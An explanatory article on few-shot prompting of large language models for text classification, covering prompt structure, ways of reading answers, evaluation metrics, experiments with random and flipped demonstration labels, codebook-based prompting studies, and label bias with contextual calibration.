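# Few-shot prompting for classification with large language models: methods, reliability and reporting

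## How a language model is used as a classifier

Text classification means assigning a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a film review positive or negative, or a news item sport or business. For a long time, this required training a separate model for each task on thousands of hand-labelled texts. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can classify text without further training. The user writes a prompt that describes the task or shows some labelled examples, puts the new text at the end, and takes the class from what the model predicts next. This is called zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains no examples, few-shot when it contains a handful, and many-shot when it contains dozens to thousands.

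Classifiers of this kind are quick to build but easy to misjudge, because their scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and how the answer is read from the output, as well as on the model.

### The parts of a prompt

A much-used small example comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, who studied OpenAI's GPT-3:

```
Input: Subpar acting.     Sentiment: Negative
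Input: Beautiful film.    Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.           Sentiment:
```

"Amazing." is the test item, the text to classify. The two lines above it are demonstrations, or labelled examples. "Negative" and "Positive" are the label words, which stand for the classes; "Bad" and "Good" could be used instead. The template is the fixed wording and layout around these parts, here "Input:", "Sentiment:" and the line breaks. The demonstrations also have an order, and Zhao and colleagues found that changing the order alone could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy.

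This prompt contains no instruction. The model has to infer from two examples that the task is sentiment and that only two answers are allowed. Many prompts do open with an instruction, and Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the general case as a formula:

prompt = I ⊕ T(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ T(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ Q(x)

Here ⊕ joins pieces of text, I is the instruction, T formats a demonstration with text xᵢ and label yᵢ, Q formats the test item x, and k is the number of demonstrations. When k is 0, the prompt contains only the instruction and the test item. To classify a thousand reviews, the user typically keeps everything except Q(x) fixed and runs the prompt once for each review.

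A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these next-token probabilities sum to one. To produce text, software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The temperature setting controls how the software picks. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. The context window is the number of tokens the model can handle at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for perhaps 10 to 100 demonstrations. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model from July 2026, has a window of about 1.05 million tokens according to LLM Reference's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, so space now rarely limits the number of demonstrations.

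### Two ways of reading the answer

To classify "Amazing." by label-probability scoring, the evaluator runs the model once and looks at the probabilities for the token that would follow the final "Sentiment:". Suppose "Positive" has a probability of 0.60 and "Negative" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The evaluator ignores the remainder and picks the more probable label, "Positive". Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to one gives 0.80 and 0.20, a rough measure of how strongly the model favours the answer.

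"Positive", "positive" and "POSITIVE" are different tokens to a model, and a preceding space can produce another. The system described in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True", does the same for "False", and compares the totals. When a label spans several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities. Every extra token shrinks the product, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tests two corrections. One divides the label's log-probability by its number of characters, and the other subtracts the log-probability the label would have without the question.

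Such choices can change which model scores best. Qian and colleagues tested six small Norwegian models under two setups. Both setups used five demonstrations and scored answers by probability, but they ranked the models in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is a complete reversal). "Five-shot, scored by probability" is therefore an incomplete description of a test. The setups differed in five settings, so the result doesn't show which settings changed the ranking.

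Generated-answer scoring extracts the class from text the model writes. For the input "Amazing.", the ideal output is the single word "Positive", though "The sentiment is positive." is also easy to handle. "Positive rather than negative" is harder because it contains both label words. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) counts an output with two labels, or with none, as no answer.

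The parser, the program that extracts the label, can therefore introduce errors. Dwivedi and Soni found that their first parser had rejected valid answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After they fixed the parser, some of the model's scores rose by up to 206%, although its output had not changed.

The two methods can also give different classes for the same item. Suppose a chat model puts nearly all its first-token probability on "Sure". Label-probability scoring then compares the small probabilities left for "Positive" and "Negative", and the written reply may well name the class that scored lower. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagreed for six chat models from 2023 and early 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the most probable first letter differed from the written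 answer on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Its accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token. On opinion questions, where refusals were common, the mismatch reached 66.2%. Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2, a model of the same size from another company, mismatched on only 10.2% of MMLU questions and scored almost the same either way. The mismatch rate therefore depends heavily on the model, and a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

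A vague prompt causes a different failure. Pecher and colleagues gave open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters film reviews followed by openings such as "All in all, the film was", with no task description or list of labels. After the review "Amazing.", a model could reasonably continue with "a delight", which contains neither label word. In the generated-answer test, prompts this bare often did no better than guessing. Label-probability scoring still returned a class every time, because it picks whichever label has the higher probability, but for Llama 3.1 8B the label probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹. Pecher and colleagues regard many such decisions as close to random. That seems a fair warning, but it doesn't hold in every case. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews well despite small label probabilities, so the ratio between two tiny probabilities can still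 carry information.

Evaluators often have no choice of method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used probabilities for models with downloadable weights and generated text for closed models, whose probabilities were unavailable. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes probability scoring as the standard for testing models during their initial training, and generated answers as the standard for finished models since about 2024. Some commercial models have recently begun to offer label probabilities again. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested "typed decision models", including one from OpenAI, which take a text and a question and return a probability for every permitted answer.

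### Where the method came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, made few-shot prompting widely known. The usual alternative then was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they used label-probability scoring and gave the answers meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

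Brown and colleagues' results on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, are now dated but explain the excitement about few-shot prompting. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's roughly 125,000 training examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Demonstrations could therefore replace task-specific training on some tasks, but they failed outright on others. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, even after Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings.

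Prompting has not made fine-tuning obsolete. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan tested Jev, a typed decision model, on 46 English test sets from recent research papers, giving it the label definitions but no examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labelled data.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

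The 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model continues patterns, and a question alone gives it little pattern to continue, so evaluators show it examples. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests paired with suitable responses, so it can usually follow an instruction such as "classify this review" without examples. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The first token after the prompt is then normally the start of the reasoning, so it makes little sense to read the class from that position.

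Findings often fail to transfer between these types of model. Pecher and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same five small models and found that tuning raised accuracy by roughly 6 to 21% when the prompt stated the task and the labels, and by 1 to 15% when it did not. Some of that gain may be leakage, if the further training included the test data. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines the first token of answers to school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with the twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million, barely changed how often it reached the right answer. In the base version, the same change cut correct answers from 70.0% to 55.3%. These tokens began worked solutions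 and were not class labels, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be careful with first-token probabilities from tuned models.

The value of demonstrations has also changed. According to Lambert, evaluators had largely moved to zero-shot prompts for instruction-tuned and reasoning models by early 2025. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) offers one reason. It found that on mathematics, worked examples helped recent strong models mainly with the output format, and zero-shot prompts usually did as well or better. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked examples lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model it tested on hard mathematics and science questions, and that adding more examples lowered it further. These findings may not apply to classification, which neither paper studied, because labelling sentiment doesn't require a long derivation and demonstrations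 can show what annotators meant by a label.

### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading when classes differ in size. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the negative reviews.

F1 measures performance on one class at a time. Precision (P) is the share of items assigned to the class that belong there, recall (R) is the share of the class's items that the classifier found, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The always-positive classifier has an F1 of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, for a macro F1 of about 0.47. Real systems show similar gaps between classes. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) used Google's Gemini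 3 Flash, zero-shot, to sort reports of attacks by type. The model scored an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, the most common type, and 0.07 on the class "Unknown". A fine-tuned model, which had learned from labelled data how the human coders used that class, scored 0.65 on it.

Both measures describe a single prompt. To see how much the results depend on the prompt, an evaluator runs several prompts that pose the same task and reports the spread in scores, usually as a mean and standard deviation. Pecher and colleagues used ten prompts of each kind. Some evaluators report the best prompt's score instead of the mean, which always gives a number at least as high. Scores also vary with the sample of test items, separately from the variation across prompts. At 90% accuracy on 200 items, this sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way.

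Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best needs a development set of labelled items for choosing the prompt and a separate test set for measuring accuracy once the choice is final. With only one set, some of the best prompt's lead will be luck on those items. Where a benchmark provided both sets, Brown and colleagues tried different numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best number on the test set. This prevents the selection from inflating the test score, but it also means that a "few-shot" result can depend on many more labelled examples than the prompt contains.

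### What a better score can mean

The easiest thing to establish about a prompt is whether it raises accuracy. This requires changing only the prompt and keeping the model, test items and scoring method the same. Dwivedi and Soni did this on 200 news items and found that one demonstration raised the macro F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.865.

Testing whether the gain is stable takes more runs, with other wordings, examples, data and models. On the same 200 items, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two. Part of that fall may be a parsing artefact. Dwivedi and Soni list "Sci/Tech" among the spellings their corrected parser accepts, but the search pattern they print would miss it, so the parser may still have counted some valid answers as errors.

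It is hard to judge a model's ability from its score, because the score also depends on the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 154 contract clauses, asking whether each contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, the model answered "yes" to nearly every clause and got 53.9% right, close to guessing. With the examples removed, leaving only the rule, the clause and a request for yes or no, it got 92.9% right, which shows that the low score came from the standard prompt rather than a lack of ability.

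## What examples tell the model that instructions do not

Demonstrations lowered GPT-5.4's score on contract clauses and raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on news items. Their effect depends on what information they carry and whether the model already has it from its instructions or training.

### Four kinds of information in one example

Suppose a researcher wants to identify promises in chat messages from a public goods game, an economics experiment in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The instruction reads "Label the message Promise if the player commits to contributing, and Empty talk otherwise." One player has written "I'll put in 15 if you two do."

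The definition leaves this message open. The player commits to something, but only on a condition, and two careful people could label it differently. Now the researcher adds a demonstration to the prompt:

```
Message: Count me in for 20 as long as nobody backs out.
Label: Promise
```

The demonstration settles the case because it is also a conditional offer and is labeled "Promise". (Both messages are fictional.) The demonstration also shows that "Promise" is an allowed label, that the answer is a bare label after the word "Label:", and that the inputs are short, chatty messages about money. Only the pairing of the demonstration's message with its label shows how to classify conditional offers.

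To find out which kind of information a model uses, an experimenter can spoil one kind and leave the rest alone:

| What the demonstration conveys | How to spoil it |
|---|---|
| The set of labels | Use random English words as labels |
| The answer format | Show messages without labels, or labels without messages |
| The kind of input | Replace the messages with unrelated sentences |
| The rule linking input to label | Keep the messages and the label set, but assign the labels at random |

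### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran all four tests in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. For the random-label test, they used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. Each prompt held 16 random demonstrations from the training data, and they repeated each test with five different draws. For GPT-3 and one other large model, they used only six datasets and three draws because resources were limited.

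They scored every model by two methods, which is why they count 12 models in their abstract. The "direct" method is ordinary label-probability scoring, while the "channel" method compares the probability of the text given each label.

Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In tests on nine of the datasets, corrupting the other kinds of information lowered scores more. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. Using unrelated sentences as inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. Demonstrations that didn't pair inputs with labels were about as useful as none, or worse.

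Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned the rule already. A model trained on a vast number of film reviews hardly needs 16 more to connect "Beautiful film" with "Positive". But the prompt still has to specify the task and the two words allowed as answers.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar view of early chat models by comparing each item's answer with and without five demonstrations. An answer could fall outside the label set, express a permitted label in wording that the parser missed, or give a label that the parser recognised. If an item moved into the last group and was correct, they credited the gain to the label set or the format. For items with a recognised label both times, they measured what they call discrimination:

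discrimination = (items that went from wrong to right − items that went from right to wrong) / all items

The study tested two versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on nine classification datasets. Examples improved results for every model and task by showing the label set and the format. Their effect on discrimination, the model's ability to choose the correct label, was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. An instruction that listed the permitted labels did about as well as the examples. A sentence could therefore do much of what the examples did for these models, as can current software that forces the model to return a permitted label.

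The label set can also mislead models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations of easy tasks, such as deciding whether a phrase describes a dog or a cat. When all eight carried the label "cat", accuracy on the dog items was 12% or lower for every model. Qwen3-8B got 42% of them right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels instead, the four models tested put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Models in the study could do the task well with no demonstrations.

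This helps explain why random labels did so little harm in the 2022 experiments. Sixteen labels drawn at random from the correct set nearly always include every class, so the model still sees every possible answer. The problem may be milder in chat models. For Llama 3.2 3B in its usual chat format, the gap Liu measured shrank to 18 points, though the benefit varied between model families.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

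Random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the rule in its examples. In a two-class task, about half of the labels are correct by chance, so the examples contradict each other and support no rule. Flipped labels are a stronger test because they consistently support the opposite of the usual rule.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), from researchers at Google and two universities, describes such a test. The prompts held 16 demonstrations per class, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score close to zero. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI successor to GPT-3, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that of the GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context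 Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on several model families and again found that flipped labels affected the larger models more.

The 2023 experiments also replaced labels such as "Negative" and "Positive" with "foo" and "bar", which left the demonstrations as the only clue to what a label meant. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better.

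So random labels hardly matter, and flipped labels can reverse a model's answers. A toy calculation shows how both can be true. For a two-class task, write the model's log-odds for the correct class as

log-odds = p + w·k·(2c − 1)

where p is the model's leaning before it sees any demonstrations, k is their number, w is the weight each one carries, and c is the share with correct labels. The answer is right when the total is above zero. Take p = 3, k = 32 and w = 0.2. Correct labels (c = 1) give 9.4, random labels (c = 0.5) give 3, and flipped labels (c = 0) give −3.4. The model answers correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. For a smaller model with w = 0.05, the totals are 4.6, 3 and 1.4, so its answer never changes.

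Real models are more complicated than this, but the calculation predicts that random labels should lower the probability of the correct class even where accuracy stays the same (in the first example, from 99.99% to 95%). *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found this in open models of the time. On film reviews, random labels noticeably reduced accuracy only for the largest Falcon model, but they made the probabilities worse for the smaller ones too. For Llama 2 70B, random labels made the probabilities worse on all nine tasks.

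Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 2022 experiments missed this. Those experiments measured no probabilities, used at most 16 demonstrations, and included only one model above 20 billion parameters. On some tasks the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

The averages also hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, measured plain accuracy on 17 classification datasets using the direct method. Each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, so making half the labels wrong would lower it by about 15 points. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 80 points higher with all-correct labels than with all-wrong ones. Min and colleagues had themselves reported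 that random labels lowered the same model's performance on a financial dataset by nearly 14 points.

The link with model size looks less firm now than it did in 2023. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped the labels of eight demonstrations for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, roughly chance, so the model followed neither the ordinary meaning of the labels nor the flipped one. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this is true by definition because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped labels and found that all of them improved with flipped examples, including some with little more than a billion parameters.

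Further training also affects how readily a model follows flipped labels. The 2023 experiments found that the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below chance when the labels were flipped, while the base model's fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the lost ability to follow flipped labels. Instruction tuning doesn't always weaken this ability, though, since the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels readily.

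### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task it faces and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the prompt. If a model relies on recognition alone, the pairing carries no information:

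P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the test item and y is its label. The left side gives the model the demonstrations as text-label pairs, and the right side gives it the same texts and labels without the pairing.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets, using random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols to measure learning. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points. Performance with random labels hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations, while performance with arbitrary labels improved with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real words.

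Models can learn a task from examples alone, even one that cannot have been in their training data. Kossen and colleagues took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked Llama 2 models which of the two had written each one. With enough labelled messages in the prompt, the models did significantly better than guessing.

### A large test with models from 2026

Most of these label experiments tested models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, on established benchmarks whose labels have familiar meanings. In *Much Ado about Prompting* (PLOS One, August 2026), Çelebi and Penczynski tested newer models on specialised research tasks. They used three codebooks, the written guides that researchers give to human annotators, as prompts.

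One codebook sorts 1,494 statements about contributions in a public goods game into promises and empty talk. The other two rate how many steps of strategic thinking a message reveals. In the theory behind them, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. One covers 493 messages from a voting game, with levels 0 to 3, and the other covers 851 messages from coordination games, with levels 0 to 5.

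The four models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Between 24 March and 6 April 2026, Çelebi and Penczynski made about 703,000 calls to these models, covering 1,182 combinations of model, task and prompt. Because repeated runs of one prompt can give different answers, they compared prompts item by item and counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001.

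Their minimal prompt had one-line category descriptions. For the voting game, the description was "Classify the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2, or 3", which does not explain what the levels mean. The full codebook explained the game and gave detailed rules for each category, along with the theory for the two strategic tasks. The worked examples were separate and could be added to either prompt. There were 21 examples for promises, 13 for the voting game and five for the coordination games.

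For GPT 5.4, the accuracies in percent were as follows (the second row adds the reported gains to the first):

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Minimal + examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook + examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Adding examples to the minimal prompt raised scores by 16.6, 37.4 and 20.4 points on the three tasks. Adding them to the full codebook raised scores by 14.0, 2.6 and 0.7 points, and only the first gain was significant. Every prompt specified the same structured output, so the examples can't have helped much by showing the answer format. The gains must come mainly from what the examples showed about the messages and their labels.

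Çelebi and Penczynski call promise classification "recognition-heavy", meaning that the model can rely on a concept it already has, and strategic thinking "learning-heavy", meaning that the prompt has to supply the concept. The evidence is that the written codebook added only 1.0 point on promises but more than 30 on each strategic task. Across the prompts without examples, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy on promises, while the classification instructions accounted for 58% in the voting game.

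"Recognition-heavy" doesn't seem quite right for promises, because 21 examples shouldn't have added 14 to 17 points if the model only needed to recognise a familiar concept. More likely, GPT 5.4 knew the ordinary meaning of "promise", and the examples showed how these annotators treated borderline cases, such as the conditional offer above. Alternatively, the examples may only have changed how often the model answered "promise". Shuffling the examples' labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not test this.

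Smaller models used the codebooks less well. In the voting game, the full codebook raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 53.1% to 70.8%, but the small models did best when the codebook kept the full classification rules and shortened or omitted the account of the game and theory. Adding examples to the codebook brought Qwen 3.5 9B to 82.8%, almost level with GPT 5.4.

### Formatting, personas and reasoning

In the same experiment, which tested several popular pieces of prompting advice, Çelebi and Penczynski compared Markdown headings and bullet lists with four plainer layouts. With the full codebook, only two of the 48 comparisons across models and tasks were significant, one favoring Markdown and the other a plainer layout. The minimal prompt produced more significant differences, mostly for Qwen 3.5 9B, but these also went in both directions. This fits the idea that layout matters mainly when a prompt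 is underspecified.

A role persona, such as "behavioral economist with expertise in level-k reasoning", never had a significant effect on its own when the codebook was present. A sentence naming the type of game helped GPT 5.4 in three of nine comparisons, by about 3 to 4 points. The paper counts this sentence as framing, but it also gives the model information about the task, so it is a poor example of a purely cosmetic change.

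Changes to the codebook's wording also had little effect. Translating it into Turkish or German and back moved accuracy by less than 1 point for every model when the prompt had no examples. Lengthening the codebook with relevant explanations or irrelevant text did not affect GPT 5.4. Even the raw codebook, which included payment instructions for the human annotators, worked about as well as the cleaned version.

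Reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. At the "high" setting with the minimal prompt, it raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 in the voting game. Reasoning can't recover a definition that the prompt never gave. With the full codebook, the changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points respectively, none of them significant. The other three models gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises from reasoning with the full codebook.

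On promises, GPT 5.4 with reasoning was 9.7 points less accurate with the full codebook than with the one-line definition, contrary to the paper's general advice to supply more detail. The codebook's text apparently led the model away from the annotators' judgements, and examples may have been a better guide.

### How far these results reach

The paper's main claim is that codebooks used as prompts reach 82 to 88% agreement with human annotators. That range fits only GPT 5.4, which scored 81.7, 84.0 and 88.2% with the full codebook and examples, but the paper's conclusion applies it to all four models. GPT 5.4-nano scored 72.0% on promises and 70.7% on the coordination games, and Qwen 3.5 9B scored as low as 68.2% on the coordination games.

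The scores also leave out the hardest messages. Two people labelled each message, and Çelebi and Penczynski scored only those on which both agreed. For promises, the annotators' initial agreement was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so many borderline messages must have dropped out, probably including some that a one-line definition leaves open. Accuracy on the complete set would probably be lower. Examples could help more or less there, since they might settle more cases or might fail to match a boundary on which people themselves disagreed.

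The material was also favourable, as the paper acknowledges, because players wrote about a narrow subject under known rules and the codebooks were unusually detailed. Tweets and interview transcripts vary much more, and many social-science codebooks are closer to the minimal prompt than to the full one.

### When examples and definitions can replace each other

Examples and written definitions can substitute for each other when both make clear how to label the same cases. The voting game comes closest to this. GPT 5.4 scored 84.8% with 13 examples and one-line instructions, 81.3% with the full codebook and no examples, and 84.0% with both. None of these differences was significant, so a researcher who had either the examples or the codebook would have gained little from adding the other. The labels probably made this easier, because the numbers 0 to 3 have no everyday meaning that could conflict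 with the prompt, and either the examples or the codebook could define them.

The substitution fails when one source covers cases that the other misses. Five examples were too few to illustrate all six levels in the coordination games, and adding the written codebook gained another 11.6 points. For promises, the codebook did not convey how the annotators applied the category, but the 21 examples did. A longer definition could have included the missing rule, such as "conditional offers count as promises", but only if its author had noticed that the rule was needed. A labelled example can convey such a rule even if no one has put it into words.

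When examples and definitions disagree, neither can replace the other, and the examples tend to have more influence. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved definitions between labels in three codebooks for political texts, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". Without demonstrations, Mistral 7B's answers matched the original labels more often than the new definitions on all three. On reports of US protests, 55.8% matched the original labels and 10.8% the new definitions. With the other two codebooks, most answers matched neither. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't solve this. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026), an instruction-tuned model's macro F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.165 when definitions contradicted the label names. A model trained specifically to follow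 definitions fell only to 0.522.

Mishra and colleagues then added demonstrations. When they changed every label's definition but kept the old labels on the demonstrations, Mistral's F1 score under the new definitions was 0.02. Relabelling the same demonstrations to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the codebook. Incorrect demonstrations also hurt the larger Llama 3.3 70B when the definitions were correct. Its F1 on reports of political violence fell from 0.806 to 0.430 when the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" were swapped in the demonstrations.

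These swaps deliberately go against the labels' ordinary meanings, and a definition that only sharpens a label's ordinary meaning should be easier to follow. Still, they suggest a risk when revising a codebook. If a researcher decides that conditional offers no longer count as promises and changes only the definition, the model may keep applying the old rule because the examples still reflect it.

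## Why models favour some labels, and how to correct it

Demonstrations can change accuracy without giving a model any new information about the items. For instance, the 21 examples that helped GPT 5.4 classify promises may only have changed how often it answered "Promise". Label bias is a tendency to favour some classes regardless of an item's content.

A model can have label bias even when it understands the text. Suppose a model gives four negative reviews probabilities of 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.64 for "Positive", and gives four positive reviews 0.72, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. Every positive review scores higher than every negative one, so the model can tell them apart. But label-probability scoring picks "Positive" whenever its probability is above 0.5, so it labels all eight reviews positive and gets four wrong. A cut-off of 0.68 would classify all eight correctly.

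In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that one particular sentiment prompt led GPT-3 to favour "Positive" so strongly that it gave many negative reviews a probability of being positive above 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.68, the best possible value, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. A user with only a handful of labelled examples wouldn't have known the best cut-off, but the result shows that the model's probabilities already held nearly all the information needed to classify the reviews.

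### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues investigated why GPT-3's accuracy varied so much from prompt to prompt. They drew ten sets of four labelled film reviews and tried each set in different orders with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

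They traced this instability to three biases. One of them, majority-label bias, makes the model favour labels that are frequent in the prompt. It is most obvious with a single demonstration, whose label the model often repeats. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, the small GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The bias also appeared outside classification. When the model completed factual statements after seeing four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

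Recency bias makes a model favour labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so in this case recency had more effect than the majority label. On the factual statements, the model overused the answer from the first example by 8.5 percentage points and the answer from the fourth by 16.1.

Common-token bias comes from the training data and occurs even without demonstrations. DBPedia has equal numbers of items in each class, yet GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 chose a label name had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the name was on the web, so word frequency explains a good part of the preference, but not all.

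Majority-label bias seems to be weaker in later models. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) varied the balance of labels among eight demonstrations on 197 two-class tasks, using Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Splits as uneven as six to two hardly affected bias or performance. Both worsened when one label had a single demonstration or none, which fits Liu's finding that accuracy collapsed when all eight demonstrations had the same label.

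### Contextual calibration

Finding a better cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the bias without any, by giving the model an input with no content. If "N/A" takes the place of a film review, an unbiased model should have no reason to prefer either label, so any preference it shows must come from the prompt or from training. Their correction, contextual calibration, has three steps:

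1. Put "N/A" in the place of the test item, and record the probability of each label, rescaled so that they sum to one. Call these p₀(y).
2. Run the same prompt with the real item to get its label probabilities, p(y).
3. Divide p(y) by p₀(y) for every label, and choose the label with the largest result.

With the two demonstrations "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", GPT-3 assigned the input "N/A" a probability of 61.8% for "Positive" and 38.2% for "Negative". If it then assigns a real review 55% for "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the predicted label changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

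In general, "Positive" wins under this prompt when

p / 0.618 > (1 − p) / 0.382

where p is the item's probability of being positive. This simplifies to p > 0.618. With two classes, then, contextual calibration simply moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the probability that the empty input received. The order in which the model ranks the items stays the same, so the correction can't help a model that mixes up good and bad reviews.

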